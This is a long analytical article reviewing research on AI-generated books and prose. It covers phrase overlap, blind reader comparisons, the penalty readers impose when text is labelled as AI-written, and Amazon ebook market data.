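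For each book, they calculated the share of its words that belonged to at least one rare expression. They also used an AI detector, which estimates how much of a text a language model wrote, and counted a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25% of it.

| Group of 200 books | Share of words in rare expressions |
|---|---|
| Bestsellers with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
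| Bestsellers with no detected AI text | 37.2% |
| Winners and nominees of literary awards | 19.1% |

The two groups of bestsellers differed more among the top 50 in each, where overlap was 45.0% and 37.7%. Among bestsellers with substantial AI text, overlap rose by 7.6 points with each tenfold increase in revenue. Among those without AI text, it rose by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference between these trends is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), so the link between overlap and revenue may not be specific to AI books. The link also does not show that the borrowed phrases caused the sales.

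The results show that successful AI books share more than stock phrases with earlier books, since a phrase found in only five volumes is hardly a cliché. But a good deal of overlap arises without AI. The 18-point gap between ordinary bestsellers and award-winning fiction is about four times the gap between bestsellers with and without AI text, so the type of book seems to matter more than whether a model helped to write it.

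Chakrabarty and colleagues say their measure can't establish that one book copied another. It adds up small overlaps with many books, and two novelists can independently describe a nervous stomach in the same five words. They also note that a rare expression may not have been written by a person. If some of the matching books are AI novels, part of the overlap comes from models repeating phrases from other models rather than from human writers.

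The measure also doesn't capture ideas, because it matches only exact words. A novel could take its whole plot from another book and score zero. For nonfiction about a niche subject, this leaves out most of what a writer has to lose. A test like this might have found very few matches in ChatGPT's reworded version of the Plagiarism Today column, and a historian who carefully quoted and credited an obscure book could score higher.

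## Which texts readers prefer when they do not know the author

In blind comparisons, general readers often like AI-written fiction at least as much as human fiction. Someone who reads only one AI-written story may not notice or care that it resembles thousands of others. In one large experiment, trained writers strongly preferred human passages, but they preferred the AI passages when the model had extra training on a particular author's books.

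### Trained writers against models

For that experiment, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. Each passage had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of a real passage. The outline of the Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie passage describes a woman who, emboldened by white wine, talks frankly about race at a dinner party.

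GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Judges then read one human passage and one AI passage and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to its style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works except the passage it would have to imitate. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage, with the odds ratio in brackets.

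| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to AI, then:

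Odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the writers chose the AI passage about 2.9 times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. The percentages for prompted models come from applying this formula to the published ratios. The paper describes the trained writers' early preference for human text as "six- to eight-fold", but they chose it only 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as the AI text.

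### What fine-tuning changed

Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers chose passages with higher detector scores less often. General readers' choices were much less closely related to these scores.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reversed the writers' preference by removing AI quirks such as clichés. Their analysis only partly supports this, because clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detector scores and preferences, and the three features they measured accounted for about 25% together.

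Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had no clear relation to readers' preference for the AI version, although the researchers could use only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. A writer with a small body of work may therefore be as easy to imitate as a prolific one.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The AI costs exclude the human work of turning raw AI text into a book. The judges read only short passages.

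Some details of the method favoured the fine-tuned models. The researchers generated a new passage if the first one copied the original or left out required content. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing, and they report no similar editing of the human passages. These details probably can't explain the large preference on style, but they might explain some of the trained writers' 58% preference on quality (margin of error about 52% to 63%).

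The fine-tuned results also rest on only 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human passages. Judges preferred the AI passage in more than half of the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, so the overall result did not come from a few unusually good passages. But this count combines both groups of judges, and 21 of the 24 people who judged each pair were general readers.

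General readers barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.08 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two full passages carefully would take several minutes. Random clicking would have pushed the results toward 50%, so it can't explain why readers chose the AI text 70% or 80% of the time. Skimming might explain this if it favours smooth prose.

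### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of *The New York Times* published a much larger and cruder test, a quiz with five pairs of short passages. The human authors included Cormac McCarthy, Ursula Le Guin and Carl Sagan, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* Chakrabarty and colleagues note that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. This is close to the 57% preference for prompted models among general readers in their own study.

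With so many readers, 54% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but five pairs are too few to represent human and AI writing in general. If the AI passage got 70% of the votes in one pair and 50% in each of the others, the average would be 54%.

The choice of passages was also odd. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the AI model Claude picked the human passages before writing its own versions, and that many readers of American poetry would recognise one of them at once, which means that pair was not blind for them.

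The journalist Max Read objects in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people in such tests may be guessing which text is human and then preferring that one. He cites a 2024 poetry study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which participants identified authorship correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They could apparently tell the two kinds of poem apart to some extent, but took the simpler AI poems for human work and the difficult human poems for AI work. If people want to prefer human writing, this kind of mistake would lead them to prefer AI writing.

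This explanation is plausible for the *Times* quiz, whose title told readers that it was a contest between AI and humans. It is harder to apply when readers have no reason to think AI is involved.

Read also compares the quiz to a common stage of chatbot training, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers use those choices to train the model to write answers people would pick. A quiz with paired passages therefore tests models on something close to what they were trained to do. Read still thinks most people would probably struggle to identify well-prompted AI writing and would like it better. But he expects tastes to shift, and thinks readers will come to value clumsier prose if they associate it with people.

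### Whole stories

FlowingData (2026), a site about data and design, suggests that longer passages would probably favour human writers for now, because the *Times* extracts did not require sustained coherence. The few tests of complete short stories so far don't support this, but one of them has a design too weak to establish much.

Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, Italy, three stories of about 1,300 to 1,800 words. Alberto Moravia published one in 1954, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two in imitation of its plot and style. Farrell did not tell the volunteers that AI had written any of the stories. The 18 who rated all three gave the AI stories average scores of 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10, and Moravia's 6.83.

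Individual scores typically varied by about two points, so with 18 readers, chance could easily produce a gap of half a point. The larger problem is that a single story can't represent human fiction, and recruiting more readers would not solve that. Farrell also ran the test in his home town, where some participants knew him and at least two knew about his research on AI text. One of those two correctly identified both AI stories. Other readers linked the AI stories to the Italian writers Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, while Moravia's story reminded one reader of an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby.

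*Bot or not*, a larger study, had a similar result. Its 1,498 adult participants each read a story by a human or one by an AI, and they rated the AI story as better written and more absorbing. The researchers told half the participants that a human wrote their story and the other half that ChatGPT did, so the comparison was not blind. This information also affected the ratings, but the even split means it should not account for the AI story's higher ratings.

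### Why some people spot AI text and others can't

Participants in the same research project could not tell human and AI stories apart, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). News readers did slightly better in a quiz by CJR, a journalism magazine, that asked which openings of news articles came from ChatGPT. The average score was about 60% across nearly 1,500 responses.

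*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure of 87.6%. Nineteen people judged nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets, which covered nine languages and included news, student essays and tweets. The researchers chose native speakers who studied or worked on language models because they wanted to find out how well people could do under good conditions.

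Most of these judges saw a human text beside an AI text and had to say which was which, and some saw labelled examples first. Comparing two texts is easier than judging one. Under a standard statistical model of such judgments, someone who is right about 76% of single texts would be right about roughly 84% of pairs. Pairing alone would not raise near-random guessing to 87.6% accuracy, so the judges' experience and the clues in the texts must also have mattered.

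Some clues came from formatting and had little to do with writing. AI texts often contained bullet points and formatting symbols, while many human texts were plain blocks, perhaps because collecting and converting them had removed the formatting. Judges did no better than guessing on Arabic tweets (50.1% accuracy) and Vietnamese Wikipedia text (50.7%), although only one person judged each set. When the researchers asked the models for specific details, varied structure and no bullet points, the same judges' average accuracy fell to 72.5%.

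The judges also noticed that human texts more often named particular people, places and dates, and better reflected regional, cultural and religious nuances. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood. Better prompts made the models' texts more concrete but did much less to improve their cultural nuance and variety.

Concrete detail is an unreliable clue to who wrote a text on a niche subject, because a model may have invented it. Wang and colleagues tested whether the improved texts seemed more human, not whether the added names and dates were true. A reader who takes precise details as a sign of a knowledgeable human author could believe an invented one, such as Grokipedia's false claim that Bill Adair had won an award.

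Ten judges also chose their favourite texts, and they picked the human one only about half the time. They usually preferred human writing when it was easy to identify, and AI writing when it was not. This fits Read's argument, but the texts that were easy to identify were also of a different kind from those that were hard. Judges may have preferred the human essays because they were better essays, while human summaries may have had less room to stand out. On emotional questions from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, three out of four judges preferred the AI answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean.

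### When specialists judge specialist writing

Specialists can judge whether a text is correct and useful, which general readers often can't. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each answered a clinical question in 200–300 words. Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions after searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then judged the four answers to each of five other questions without knowing who had written them.

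The human answer was the favourite in 26 of the 50 judgments, about twice what chance would give. But Sonnet, the strongest model, scored almost as high as the specialists for correctness (9.12 out of 10, against 9.14). The gap in usefulness was wider (7.34 against 8.14), though just short of statistical significance.

The judges picked out the human answer 64% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Some may therefore have favoured a text because they thought a colleague had written it. They also gave practical reasons for their preferences, including better references, drug doses and signs of clinical experience. The models worked only from the abstracts of papers, which often leave out such details. An agent that can read full papers might therefore close part of the gap, though it would still have no experience of treating patients.

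In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three liver surgeons judged 14 short articles, ten by AI tools and four by surgeons in training. They identified the source correctly about 79% of the time, compared with the 71% they would have scored by calling every article AI-written. The references differed more clearly, since PubMed listed all of those in the human articles but only 46% of those in the AI articles. That weakness comes largely from tools that don't search properly, since Sonnet lost no points for fabricated citations in the headache study.

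Length can make experts' preferences harder to interpret too. For *OpenScholar* (2024), scientists wrote answers to 108 research questions, spending almost an hour on each. Experts often preferred the answers from OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers, because they covered more. But those answers were at least twice as long as the scientists' answers. Shortened versions still won or tied in 75% of comparisons, so length was not the only reason experts preferred them.

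Peer review is a better test of original analysis, because a reviewer has to find problems in a new paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper.

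However, only 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewers. Each model could make at most five criticisms, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average. This limit may have raised the models' percentages by leading them to leave out minor points. The comparison was also not blind, because the scientists had to say which AI reviewers matched the human ones.

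Kim and colleagues found that a common cause of the models' mistakes was limited knowledge of a subfield's methods. This matters for niche writing because a small group of specialists may share such conventions without spelling them out in print. Pairs of AI reviewers also made the same criticism about six times as often as pairs of human reviewers.

In a survey for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 47% of committee members who used AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch. 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have noticed.

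### What blind comparisons leave out

In the experiment with trained writers, both sides received an outline of what to write. This was a sensible way to compare prose, but it meant that neither side had to find something to say. If Vigen's post about the footbridge were tested the same way, a model would be given the former pupil's memories, the survey date and the 1955 newspaper report to write up. Readers might well prefer its version, even though Vigen had found all the material.

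A short extract would also leave out much of what his readers enjoyed, since the false leads make the final discovery satisfying. Nobody has shown in a blind comparison whether readers would prefer an AI version of a 6,000-word account, let alone a novel.

The readers in these studies did not choose their subjects. Someone paid to compare two passages may prefer the smoother one, while someone with a broken program wants instructions that work. The *Times* quiz included a pair of science passages but asked only which one people liked better, so a false explanation could have won. These choices also do not show what people would pay for, because the readers paid nothing and were not told who wrote each passage.

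The specialist studies come closer to testing usefulness, but headache medicine and liver surgery have large published literatures. A blind comparison might be impossible for a subject with only five experts, because each would probably recognise the others' discoveries and opinions.

Researchers could test the writing and the research separately. To measure how much readers value a specialist's prose, they could give the specialist's unpublished notes to a model and ask readers to compare the result with the specialist's own write-up. To measure how much of the specialist's research an agent could replace, they could have one investigate the same question without the notes, then check its account and the specialist's against the original documents.

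## What changes when readers are told who wrote a text

In blind comparisons, general readers often choose a model's prose over a person's, but many like the same prose less once they learn that a model wrote it. Researchers call this drop in ratings the disclosure penalty. They give readers the same text with randomly assigned labels saying who wrote it, so any clear difference in average ratings between large groups must come from the label.

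Messingschlager and Appel (2022) used human-written stories in two experiments and told some readers that an AI was the author. Other researchers use AI text and tell some readers that a person wrote it. The most informative experiments combine both kinds of text with both labels, because they show how much the label matters compared with the writing. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes one such experiment, in which readers reacted badly to the AI label whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story.

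### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024 for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In most of the experiments, American adults rated a short poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a poet or an earlier participant had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

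They then looked for anything that would shrink the penalty. They varied whether the text used the first person, whether it was a poem or a story, and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. They asked some participants to judge artistry and others to judge coherence. In one experiment, some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities.

Nothing the team tried reliably reduced the penalty for stories that readers were told an AI wrote. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not when the team repeated it with revised stories. Giving the AI a name and a gender made the penalty larger once, then made no clear difference in two further attempts. With so many comparisons, a few effects will appear by chance, so the repeats were essential.

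Human involvement didn't reduce the penalty either. The last experiment used five stories that had won a writing competition. Their average appeal fell by 0.393 points when participants thought an AI had written the story, and by 0.390 points when they thought a person had written it using AI. A specialist who uses a model to tidy a draft could therefore face the same penalty as someone who generates the whole text. But participants learned only that the writer had used AI, so they may have assumed that the AI wrote most of the story.

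As Manav Raj points out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, these experiments can't show whether AI writing is any good, because they changed only the label. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, also varied the story. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the published version had 1,682 participants, more than the preprint, and that they rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that the author was human raised ratings by about 3%.

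On those figures, a story correctly labelled as AI-written would still score slightly higher than one correctly labelled as human-written. But the study used only six stories, so its comparison of human and AI writing is much less reliable than its estimate of the label's effect.

### The same bias in people and models

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. For *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of these pieces in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Their 556 participants saw the versions in pairs and chose the one that better matched a named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One group saw no author labels, another saw the correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

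| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define the bias as the gap between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. They also express it as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

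h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share choosing GPT-4's version under swapped labels and p₂ is the share under true labels. The effect size is 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The 13.7-point difference overstates what a writer would lose by being honest about who wrote a text, because it compares a true label with a false one. GPT-4's versions lost 7.5 points among people when they had true labels instead of no labels. The human label also named Queneau, so some participants may have deferred to a famous author.

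In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points, so the models weren't reacting only to GPT-4's name. The bias could matter to writers because companies already use models to grade essays and rank creative work. Haverals and Martin suggest that models picked it up from human writing during training, though their experiments don't test this. Models have no obvious need for human company, so a bias towards text labelled as human can exist without the reasons people usually give for it.

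### Why readers mark AI text down

Readers may care who wrote a text because they doubt that AI text is accurate, respect the effort of writing, want contact with a person, or want somebody to answer for mistakes. Doubts about accuracy could fade as models improve, but a more accurate model wouldn't give readers contact with a person.

The penalty also applies to poems and invented stories, so accuracy can't fully explain it, though accuracy seems to matter more for factual writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from an encyclopedia entry to a letter for a friend in hospital. Participants rated each text's author, were told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the sentences, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts, with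 light human correction.

Ratings fell further as the stated percentage rose. Likability fell most for people who wrote personal letters, by 3.8 points more than for people who wrote factual descriptions, on a scale spanning 42 points. The letter-writers' competence ratings, however, fell less than those of the people who wrote descriptions. When a friend used AI, participants seem to have doubted the friend's kindness more than their ability.

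Nakano and colleagues also sorted 929 explanations that participants gave for their ratings. The most common complaint, made in 144 responses, was that the author had lost credibility or expertise. More than half of these responses concerned descriptive or analytical texts, and only seven concerned letters. Another 82 responses objected that the occasion was wrong for AI, and about two-thirds of those concerned letters or persuasive texts, including an apology. So a writer on a niche subject is more likely to face doubts about credibility than objections about the occasion. One participant thought AI was a good way to obtain specialised information but couldn't tell whether the author had checked it.

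People's explanations for their ratings aren't always reliable. In 132 responses, participants blamed a mechanical or awkward style, although the text hadn't changed since their first rating. The study's purpose was also obvious by then, and some may have lowered their ratings because they thought they should.

The evidence on effort is mixed. People cited a lack of human effort in 103 of the explanations, and three-quarters of these came from people who thought AI had produced at least half the text. In some of Raj and colleagues' experiments, the penalty disappeared when they adjusted statistically for how much effort readers thought the author had made. But in one of these experiments, adjusting for meaningfulness, emotional response or authenticity instead also removed the penalty. A reader who has come to dislike a story may rate it lower on all these measures, so the adjustments can't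 show which judgement came first.

Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation, because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured authenticity. But authenticity includes both respect for effort and the wish for a human author, so those results don't separate the two. Their experiment with the prize-winning stories helps more. If readers mainly reward effort, the penalty should have been smaller for a person who worked with AI than for AI alone, but it was the same.

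Accountability has had the least attention. Researchers could test it by giving readers a factual article labelled as AI-written and telling some of them that a named editor had checked every claim and would correct any mistakes. To control for doubts about accuracy, they could tell all the readers that independent experts had found no errors. If the editor's involvement still reduced the penalty for the AI label, that would suggest readers want someone to take responsibility. The test wouldn't work with fiction, which has few claims to correct.

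The penalty may also depend on the reader. In Nakano and colleagues' study, people who reported more skill with AI were more forgiving, and some admired its use. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by familiarity with AI tools, but they measured opinions of the text, while Nakano and colleagues measured opinions of the author. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty will shrink as people get used to AI.

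Il Foglio calls the preference for human authors "an aesthetic prejudice". That is fair when the words are identical and the story is fiction. On a thinly covered subject, however, readers can infer something about the content from who wrote it. Models working from memory often invent obscure details, and readers have little to check them against. It is therefore sensible to trust Vigen's account of a former pupil's memories more because he spoke to her.

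### What the penalty is worth in money

Readers lose nothing by giving a text a lower rating. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would also pay less for a story if they were told AI wrote it. In December 2024, they gave 654 Americans a story by GPT-4 about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. They told half the participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe it was by Jason Brown, an acclaimed fiction writer.

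The story broke off in the middle. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price and read the ending, while everyone else kept the money and didn't read it. An honest bid is the best strategy under these rules, because people who bid too high risk paying more than the ending is worth to them, and people who bid too low risk missing it at a price they would have accepted.

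The AI label clearly lowered ratings of the story, by 0.28 standard deviations. Yet the two groups' average bids differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the amount of typing they offered to do differed by less than 2%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing. Among these people, the AI label reduced ratings by half a standard deviation but did not significantly lower their bids. When asked why they valued human writing more, 81% of them said it was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods.

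This is good evidence against a large effect on payment, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. The average bid was about 18 cents, and people who rated the story one standard deviation higher tended to bid 4.8 cents more. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would reduce bids by about 1.3 cents, or 7%. The published figures imply a larger margin of error, roughly 2 cents either way.

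Participants had also already read half the story, so they may have wanted to know how it ended regardless of who wrote it. Someone deciding whether to start a story or buy a book doesn't have that curiosity. People in the AI group were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line, which suggests some read less carefully even though they spent about as long reading.

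Raj and colleagues included a simpler test in one of their experiments, letting 864 participants give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample. The AI label made no significant difference to whether they did. This adds only a little evidence, because the plain AI label didn't clearly reduce the story's appeal in that experiment either.

Both tests used fiction, small sums and people who had signed up for a paid survey. Someone who subscribes to a specialist's newsletter, by contrast, may be paying partly so that the specialist can continue, and may want other people to know it. Abel and Johnson accept that people might pay more for human work in public, where their choice would signal their values. Neither experiment can show how much of what subscribers pay is due to these motives.

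### When readers have to take the label on trust

Outside an experiment, readers rarely get a reliable label. University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. People who knew that AI had written a message thought less of the sender. But most of those who were told nothing about the authorship never considered AI, even if they used it for their own writing. Senders who kept quiet about using AI therefore mostly avoided the harsher judgment that honest senders received. Readers may be more suspicious of a book or a website than of a personal message.

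Readers can't know who wrote a text from suspicion alone. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by people from news written by six language models. In the Villanova research, readers shown a human story beside an AI story picked out the human one about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People with experience of AI did better, but those who knew fiction well did not.

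Writers who use AI thus have a reason to hide it and little chance of being caught. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people to imagine reading or writing various texts. Those who imagined reading thought disclosing AI use was more necessary than those who imagined writing. Participants also thought it more necessary when the writer could not have done the AI's part alone, or had put a lot of AI text directly into the final version. The writer's effort had no significant effect, which does not fit well with the idea that readers mainly care about hard work.

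Readers and writers disagreed most sharply about writers who let the AI take the lead, which made readers think disclosure more necessary and writers think it less necessary. If people behave as they answered, the texts readers most want labelled will be among those writers are least willing to label. If labelling were voluntary, the penalty for disclosing AI use would then fall on writers who are unusually honest or who used AI in ways they found easy to admit.

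A label for human work puts the burden of disclosure on people who write without AI. The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, has introduced one for books. Nakano and colleagues' study offers some evidence that such a label could help. In 90 of its evaluations, participants learned that AI had written none of the text. In 58 of the comments on these texts, people were pleased or said the news had not changed their view, and some thought the author more capable or sincere. Nakano and colleagues compare this with the premium on handmade goods, although their participants did not pay for anything.

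A label saying that a person wrote a book is useful only if most of those who use it are telling the truth. Suppose people wrote half of all books, every human author uses the label, and a quarter of AI books carry it falsely. A labelled book then has an 80% chance of being human work. If people wrote only a tenth of all books and the rate of cheating stayed the same, that chance would fall to 31%. A label that works fairly well today could therefore become unreliable as the share of AI books grows, even if nobody becomes less honest.

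Writers on niche subjects can offer evidence of their research instead. Anyone who doubts Vigen's account can look up the 1955 newspaper report about the footbridge or ask the state for the engineering drawings. This may satisfy readers who worry about accuracy, but it can't prove that he wrote the post himself, because a model could have written it from his notes. Readers who want to hear from a person still have to take his word for it.

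## What book sales show

Amazon requires self-publishing authors to report AI-generated text, but it doesn't share this information with shoppers. Its sales data therefore show what readers buy when they have no reliable label identifying AI-generated text.

Two studies from 2026 use data from Amazon's ebook shop. One covers books of every kind and estimates how much readers gain from the additional titles made possible by AI. The other covers self-published fiction and examines whether those titles reduce other books' earnings.

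### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon in 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025. Authors and publishers released about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 by late 2025. Growth was fastest in nonfiction, though it varied by category. Between 2022 and 2025, peak monthly releases grew 9.1-fold in travel but fell slightly in education and teaching.

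Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel used a book's number of ratings as a measure of its readership. In older data that included sales estimates, the logarithms of ratings and sales had a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months. Even at 0.6, ratings account for only 36% of the variation in sales, so they are a poor guide to any one book's sales, though a reasonable guide to averages over thousands of books.

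Older books have also had longer to collect ratings. To allow for this, the researchers counted ratings in February and April 2026, worked out how fast the count grows at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. The projections for recent books assume that they will gain ratings as older books did, and nearly all of those older books were written without AI. If readers lose interest in AI books sooner, the projections for AI books are too high.

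The researchers then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, the AI detector that flagged most of the prompted passages in the experiment with trained writers. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023 but found some in more than half of those from 2025. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and worse sales ranks, so the gap isn't only due to their readers being less likely to leave ratings.

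Human writers kept publishing at about the same rate after AI books arrived. The published figures imply about 1.35 million new ebooks without detected AI text in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025, compared with 1.29 million new ebooks of all kinds in 2022.

### What readers gain from the additional books

More books can benefit readers even if the average book gets worse. Reimers and Waldfogel begin with a simple case in which the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the mix of good and bad stays the same. The top tenth grows from 100 books to 200, so the new 200th-best book is as good as the old 100th-best, and the new 100th-best is better than the old one.

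Average use per book fell as releases grew, but the number of good books can rise even as their share falls. If releases triple from 1,000 to 3,000 while the share of good books halves from 10% to 5%, the number of good books rises from 100 to 150. Something like this happened in the middle of the market. Where releases grew quickly, a category's 200 most-used books each month were no more popular than before, but books at lower ranks were more popular.

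To estimate what this is worth, the researchers used a logit model, a standard description of how people choose among many products. In its simplest form, consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, is proportional to:

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

Here δ is a book's appeal, worked out from how many people use it, and Σ means adding up e^δ for every book. The 1 stands for the option of choosing none of them. The researchers' full version also lets new books compete more closely with each other than with everything else people could do:

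ln(1 + (Σe^(δ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, this is the same as the first formula. When σ is close to 1, a new book takes nearly all its readers from other new books. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, a value from their earlier research on book ratings.

The gain from additional books depends heavily on their appeal. In an invented example, suppose people choose one of 1,000 equally appealing books once for every ten times they choose none. Adding another 1,000 books with the same appeal raises surplus by 91% under the first formula and 44% under the full one. If each additional book attracts only a tenth as many readers as an old one, the gain under the full formula is about 5%.

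The actual estimates for AI books are also small:

| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | Gain in surplus from AI books | Implied share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% | 6% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% | 12% |

The last column comes from solving the model backwards for *a*, the share of all use that goes to AI books. Removing those books multiplies surplus by roughly (1 − *a*)^(1 − σ). By this estimate, more than half of the new books in 2025 received only about an eighth of the reading.

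Reimers and Waldfogel's earlier estimates were much larger. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, they wrote that AI could raise surplus by "a quarter to a half". They compared all the books released in 2023–2025 with all those released in 2020–2022, and so attributed every difference between the two periods to AI. They estimated a gain of 21% from the actual increase in releases and 53% from a hypothetical tripling. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the research organisation that circulates the paper, gives only about 5% and 10% for the same two comparisons.

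The 7.2% figure comes from the May revision, which used AI detection to compare each year's books with and without the AI titles. In the abstract of a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) write that AI books raised surplus "only modestly".

The model could not have shown that AI books made readers worse off. Adding a book to a logit model always raises surplus, because the model assumes readers lose nothing by ignoring it. Real readers spend time sorting through bad books, and Zhang and Zhang include that time in their model of a market with no middle. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have written any of the AI books by hand. It compares AI books only with other books released in the same year, and their added value would be much smaller if the comparison included everything already on sale.

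The new title replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which better describes what the study measures. Earlier versions defined quality as whatever makes people buy a book. By that definition, a careful history of Minnesota's footbridges with only 40 readers would be a bad book, even if all of them loved it.

### Who publishes AI books

AI books are less popular partly because of who writes them. Reimers and Waldfogel also collected all 479,650 ebooks released since 2008 in eight narrow subcategories, such as US travel and sports biography, and checked 9,120 recent ones for AI text. They found it in more than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before then. Among the more established group, authors whose earlier books had been more successful tended to use AI less.

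In these subcategories, AI books from 2025 received 78% fewer ratings than other books. Among books by the same author, the gap was 29%, so most of the 78% gap came from less popular authors being more likely to use AI. The remaining 29% could reflect worse writing, or authors may use AI mainly for the books they care about least.

The same-author gap was 35% in 2023. The researchers think the technology has improved, because authors who had published more AI books did not do significantly better with the next one. But the margins of error are wide enough that the gap may not have narrowed.

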